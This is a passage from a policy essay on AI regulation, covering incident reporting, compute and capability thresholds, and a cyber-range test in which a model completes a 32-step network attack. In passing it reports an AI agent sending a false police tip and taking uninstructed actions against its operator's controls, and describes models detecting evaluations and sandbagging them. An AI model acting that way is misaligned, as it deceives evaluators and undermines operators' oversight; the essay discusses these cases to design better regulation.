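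A short reporting deadline would not have been enough, however. Anthropic did not detect the false police tip until late September, about two months after its model sent it. Since deadlines usually run from discovery, a 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay by a few days at most. A company also has to keep good records of what its agents do and check them often. Reports from outsiders can help too, and Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

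Officials would also need a way to sort the reports. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. If a regulator received 30,000 reports and its staff could read 50 a day, reading them all would take 600 working days, or more than two years.

The federal government began to build a reporting system in October. The Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Their guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it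 affects nobody outside the company, so the visa applications would probably qualify. The agencies also advise developers to report near misses, keep records that no one can secretly alter, and find the cause of an incident before restarting a system.

Some members of Congress now want checks before internal use as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a House discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others, combining rules and liability much as the economists recommended. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release, with private organisations checking the models.

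The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, officials would still depend largely on developers to notice and report what their AI agents had done.

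## How can a law decide which models need approval?

To select the models most likely to be dangerous, a law needs a trigger, meaning a fact about the model, its developer or its use that makes approval necessary. Existing laws and proposals use five. None of them measures danger directly, and each has its own weak points:

| Trigger | Who can verify it | When it is known | How a company can avoid it |
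|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Train a small model on a large one's answers, or use more computation when the model runs |
| Measured capability | Expert testers with access to the model | During and after training | Choose easy tests, or get the model to do badly in them |
| The developer's size | Accountants, from the company's books | Before training | Split the spending among related companies |
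| Use | The regulator, from the product's functions and advertising | When the company designs the product | Sell a general tool and leave the use to the customer |
| Audience or public influence | The operator, from its user numbers, or officials by judgement | The likely audience before launch, the real one only afterwards | Offer the service only to businesses or selected partners |

### Use and audience

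The FDA's rules show that a trigger based on use suits the hospital triage tool much better than a general-purpose model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training. A business that only uses the model has little chance of detecting them.

Such a trigger can also cover far more than its drafters intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

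Selecting models by audience has a different problem, because an unreleased model has no users to count. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this kind of threshold for online platforms, imposing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users. China avoids the problem by asking whether a service could influence public opinion, but this leaves officials a lot of discretion. Neither test fits the worst dangers, since a model with only 100 users can cause serious harm if one of them uses it to attack a power grid.

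### How to calculate training compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes during training.

The 6 is an approximation. For each token, every active parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

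| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense model | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 10^26 FLOP |
| The same model with twice the data | 1 trillion | 33.3 trillion | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Sparse model | 49 billion | 16.7 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same sparse model with more data | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, uses only some of them. The sparse model in the table might have a trillion parameters in total, but after processing as much text as the dense model, it would still be below half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If the formula in a law used the total number of parameters, the result would be about 20 times the number of operations the chips had performed.

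The invented company's model matches the second row. Officials could also check the total computation used to train it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. A cloud company has these figures in its records and doesn't need to see the model, data or code.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*, though they accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more abilities, and more abilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect.

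Supporters of compute thresholds argue that the alternatives work less well at the start of the process. A developer plans its compute before training, so it knows from the first day whether it must protect the weights from theft. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. By one estimate, renting the chips for a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, ten times as much as for 10^25, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

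A compute threshold is harder to cheat than a test score. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a less capable model, whereas it can lower a test score without making the model any safer.

Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models deserve attention, not which safeguards they need. American environmental regulators similarly first check whether a pollutant's concentration is above a set level, and only then study the risk in detail.

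In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A compute threshold also treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

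Hooker recommends a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. A moving threshold would stop the list of covered models from growing indefinitely. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what its competitors released. A threshold that always selects the top few per cent would also cover the same share of models whether all of them were safe or all were dangerous.

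Much of Hooker's criticism is of compute as a measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler agree that it isn't one. Her stronger objection is that a compute threshold is useless as a filter if dangerous models can fall below it.

### What the count handles badly

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work. Advanced models must need large groups of chips that officials can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Developers could break the first condition by spreading one training run across many small sites. Several other changes could make models below the threshold dangerous.

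After the main training run, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This and other later training used to add only about 1% to total training compute, so Heim and Koessler would leave it out of the count. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share at 10% to 20% and expected it to rise. A recital to the EU AI Act includes later training in the count. A model whose main run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP would otherwise fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but if later training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is 11.25 × 10^24 and the model is above the threshold.

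Counting all the computation still doesn't solve the problem, because a little extra can add a lot of ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

A legal definition would also have to settle smaller questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether it should count a failed experiment that added nothing to the model.

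**Distillation.** A developer can train a large "teacher" model and use its answers to train a small "student". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher even if its own training used less than 10^25 FLOP. The EU could still classify the student by its capabilities. A law that relies on compute alone would have to count the compute used to train the teacher as well, which is difficult if another company trained it.

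**Compute used when the model runs.** Reasoning models improve their answers by working on a problem for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's vetoed bill, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared laws that use compute thresholds and found none that imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

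Adding such a duty would be hard because the amount of computation depends on the customer. The same model may work on one request for a second and on another for a day, and the developer can't know this when it applies for approval. The gap does have some natural limit. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 given 100,000 times as much computation probably could not make good use of most of the extra.

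Better data and methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, according to Hooker.

Lowering the threshold would correct this, but it would also bring in smaller developers. Falling prices bring them in too, even if the threshold stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a $70 million training run would cost about $35 million two years later. They see reasons to raise or lower a threshold and want officials to review it every few months.

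**Specialised models.** ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP in training, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its other properties. President Biden set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, but Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. At least one model used six times that amount of compute without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones.

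### How many models are over the thresholds?

The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might belong on the list, which runs only to mid-2025. Epoch estimates that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It describes the Claude estimate as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 crossed California's threshold of 10^26.

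When developers don't publish enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from test scores. In a check against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold therefore needs records from the developer or the cloud company.

For later dates there are only forecasts:

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
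|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | More than 200 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which covers only notable models and does not count later versions built on the same training run. The other rows are median forecasts from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). In these forecasts, a threshold ten times lower would only about double the number of models officials have to deal with.

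In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

### Why a capability test shows only a lower bound

A capability threshold comes closer to what a law is meant to control, but testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers see a model break into a test network, they know it can do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or they may not have found the right way to bring it out.

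Tools are one reason for the difference. A model that can only write text may describe an attack correctly but be unable to carry it out. The same model may succeed if testers let it run commands, scan a network, keep notes and try again after an error. Attackers will add whatever tools help them, so a test with fewer tools can make a model look safer than it is.

Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can also lead to large differences in the answer. Testers may have two weeks to find the best wording, while thousands of users can keep looking for months after release.

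A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the network is unusually small or the files look invented. It might then behave more carefully than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A company also has a motive to encourage poor results if a high score would bring more duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a related danger in making the whole law depend on a model's capabilities, because a developer could avoid the law by not testing for dangerous ones. A law with a capability threshold therefore needs a separate requirement that developers run the tests.

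The EU's definition raises another difficulty because it covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that this criterion, taken alone, would cover any leading model, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. The criterion could also miss a dangerous model. One that could help with a major cyberattack in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when it may be too far behind the most advanced models to be covered.

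### A 32-step attack and a legal line

Britain's AI Security Institute uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. One attack on it has 32 steps, and a frontier model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts.

That result shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, but not how reliably. With only 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A later checkpoint (a version saved later in development) succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, for an interval of about 26% to 88%. The second version was probably better, but 10 attempts each are too few to confirm it. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

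Suppose a law used this range to decide which models need approval. The two versions would be treated differently depending on where the line was and who had to prove what:

| Approval is required if | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds at least once | Yes | Yes | A model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of crossing the line |
| It succeeds in at least half the attempts | No | Yes | Luck decides the result for models near the line |
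| Officials can show that its success rate is above 25% | No | Yes | A dangerous model escapes if officials make too few attempts |
| The developer can't show that its success rate is below 25% | Yes | Yes | Even a model that fails all 10 attempts needs approval |

The last two rows use the same 25% line and 95% intervals, and differ only in who carries the burden of proof. Ten failures in a row leave the interval's upper limit at about 31%, so the developer would need at least 13 in a row under the last rule. Officials who want a firmer answer can pay for more attempts. A score of 30 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%.

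A low threshold makes sense if crossing it leads only to closer examination. An attacker can try more than once, and a model with a 7% chance of success in each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. Refusing a release would need better evidence than one success on a test range without defenders, because a real network may have defenders who notice and respond.

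The two checkpoints also show that the date of the test matters. If the law required review only for models that succeeded in at least half their attempts, and officials tested only the earlier checkpoint, they would not review the later one.

### How quickly tests wear out

Models often reach high scores on a test within a few years. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023. Once all the leading models score near the maximum, a test no longer shows which is more capable. Its questions may also have been posted online and then included in the training data, so that a model has memorized the answers.

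This is a smaller problem for a legal line than for a ranking. If every new frontier model can complete the 32-step attack, every one of them has an ability that lawmakers wanted officials to know about, so the line is right to cover them all. But it doesn't help officials decide which models need the strictest safeguards. For that they would need a harder range, perhaps with more steps or active defenders.

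A legislature can't rewrite a statute each time this happens, but it could describe the ability in the law, such as taking over a protected company network without human help, and let an expert agency choose and replace the tests. The agency would have considerable power over which companies the law covers, so it should have to explain its choices, and courts should be able to review them.

### A secret threshold or a public one

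Under Executive Order 14409, the American cyber threshold is classified. Secrecy has some advantages. A developer that knows the exact test tasks can train its model to fail them while keeping it good at similar ones. A detailed list of tasks could also show hostile governments which abilities American officials consider most useful in an attack.

But a secret threshold makes launches hard to plan, just as the unpublished framework does. A company can also hardly dispute a classification if it doesn't know how officials reached it. Secrecy would work less well against large developers, because they could learn roughly where the threshold is after submitting several models.

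A government could run its tests like school exams, where pupils know the subject, the rules and the pass mark but not the questions. It would publish which abilities it tests, how many attempts it makes, what tools the model gets and what success rate counts. It would keep the test networks and the solutions secret, but let judges or outside experts with security clearance examine them in a dispute. A compute threshold doesn't need this secrecy, because knowing that it is 10^26 operations doesn't help a developer fake the number its chips performed.

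### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define the law's scope by developer rather than by model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, so such a threshold would need fewer updates.

Their main argument is that many dangers aren't tied to a single model. A company may guard a valuable training method badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together on a task that none could do alone. A law about individual models could miss all of these. It would also have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, whereas a company could report at regular intervals on any new abilities in its systems.

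They compare AI developers with banks. Bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, while a drug normally stays the same once it has left the factory. The comparison with banks fits a chatbot, since the developer can change it every day. Published weights are more like a drug, so officials need to examine that particular model before release.

A company could try to avoid the law by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to spot, because few companies work at the frontier and other areas of law already treat businesses under common control as one.

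They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Their sample threshold of $1 billion in research spending could already miss a large model. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for the invented company's training run would cost about $140 million. Staff and experiments would add to that, but with yearly revenue of $1 billion, the company might well spend less than the threshold on research. The law would then not cover it, even though its model is at twice California's threshold.

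Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed trigger, which would cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. It would apply to the invented company and all its models. It would also apply to small models like o1-mini if their developer had trained a large one, and covering these small models would remove part of the distillation problem.

If a law requires approval before release and its trigger identifies which companies to supervise, officials still have to decide which of those companies' releases to examine. They could require an application whenever a covered company expects a release to bring a large gain in ability, whether the company calls it a new model or an update.

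### Testing first, duties afterwards

The most promising rule combines these triggers in two stages. Compute or spending decides which models officials test, and the results decide what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler propose much the same for compute, on the principle that a crude measure should lead only to cheap and reversible duties. For the invented company, it might work like this:

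1. Before training, the company calculates that its model will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It notifies the regulator and protects the weights.
2. When the model is nearly finished, government or accredited testers measure its abilities with good tools and many attempts.
3. If the results are clearly below every capability line, the company may release the model in any form and can drop precautions that have proved unnecessary.
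4. If the model crosses a line, the company needs approval. Officials might allow the chatbot and the API with strong safeguards but refuse to let the company publish the weights.
5. If the results are unclear, the testers make more attempts before a fixed deadline.

Combining the triggers avoids the worst fault of each. The developer of a large but harmless model faces only some testing and a short delay. A developer can't avoid the capability test by not looking for dangers, because its compute or spending has already made the test compulsory.

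The rule can still miss a dangerous model at either stage. Suppose the first stage selects 90% of dangerous models for testing, and the tests identify two thirds of those. The rule then catches 60% of dangerous models, the same figure as in the earlier example of a review. Better tests could raise that to at most 90%, because the other 10% are never tested.

If Kumar and Manning are right, lowering the first threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mean about twice as many models to test, which may be manageable if most need only a quick check. Officials also need the power to include a particular model below the threshold, such as a biological model or a very capable student model, as the European Commission can. They should have to publish their reasons, or developers would have little certainty about which models the first stage covers.

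The second stage is hardest to apply to models that change after the test. Heim and Koessler would repeat the tests periodically and for each new family of models, but not after every small adjustment. That is reasonable while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train them further, typically with less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Testers would therefore have to do some of that training themselves before approving the invented company's weights. They would remove the safeguards, teach the model to hack, and then measure what it could do.
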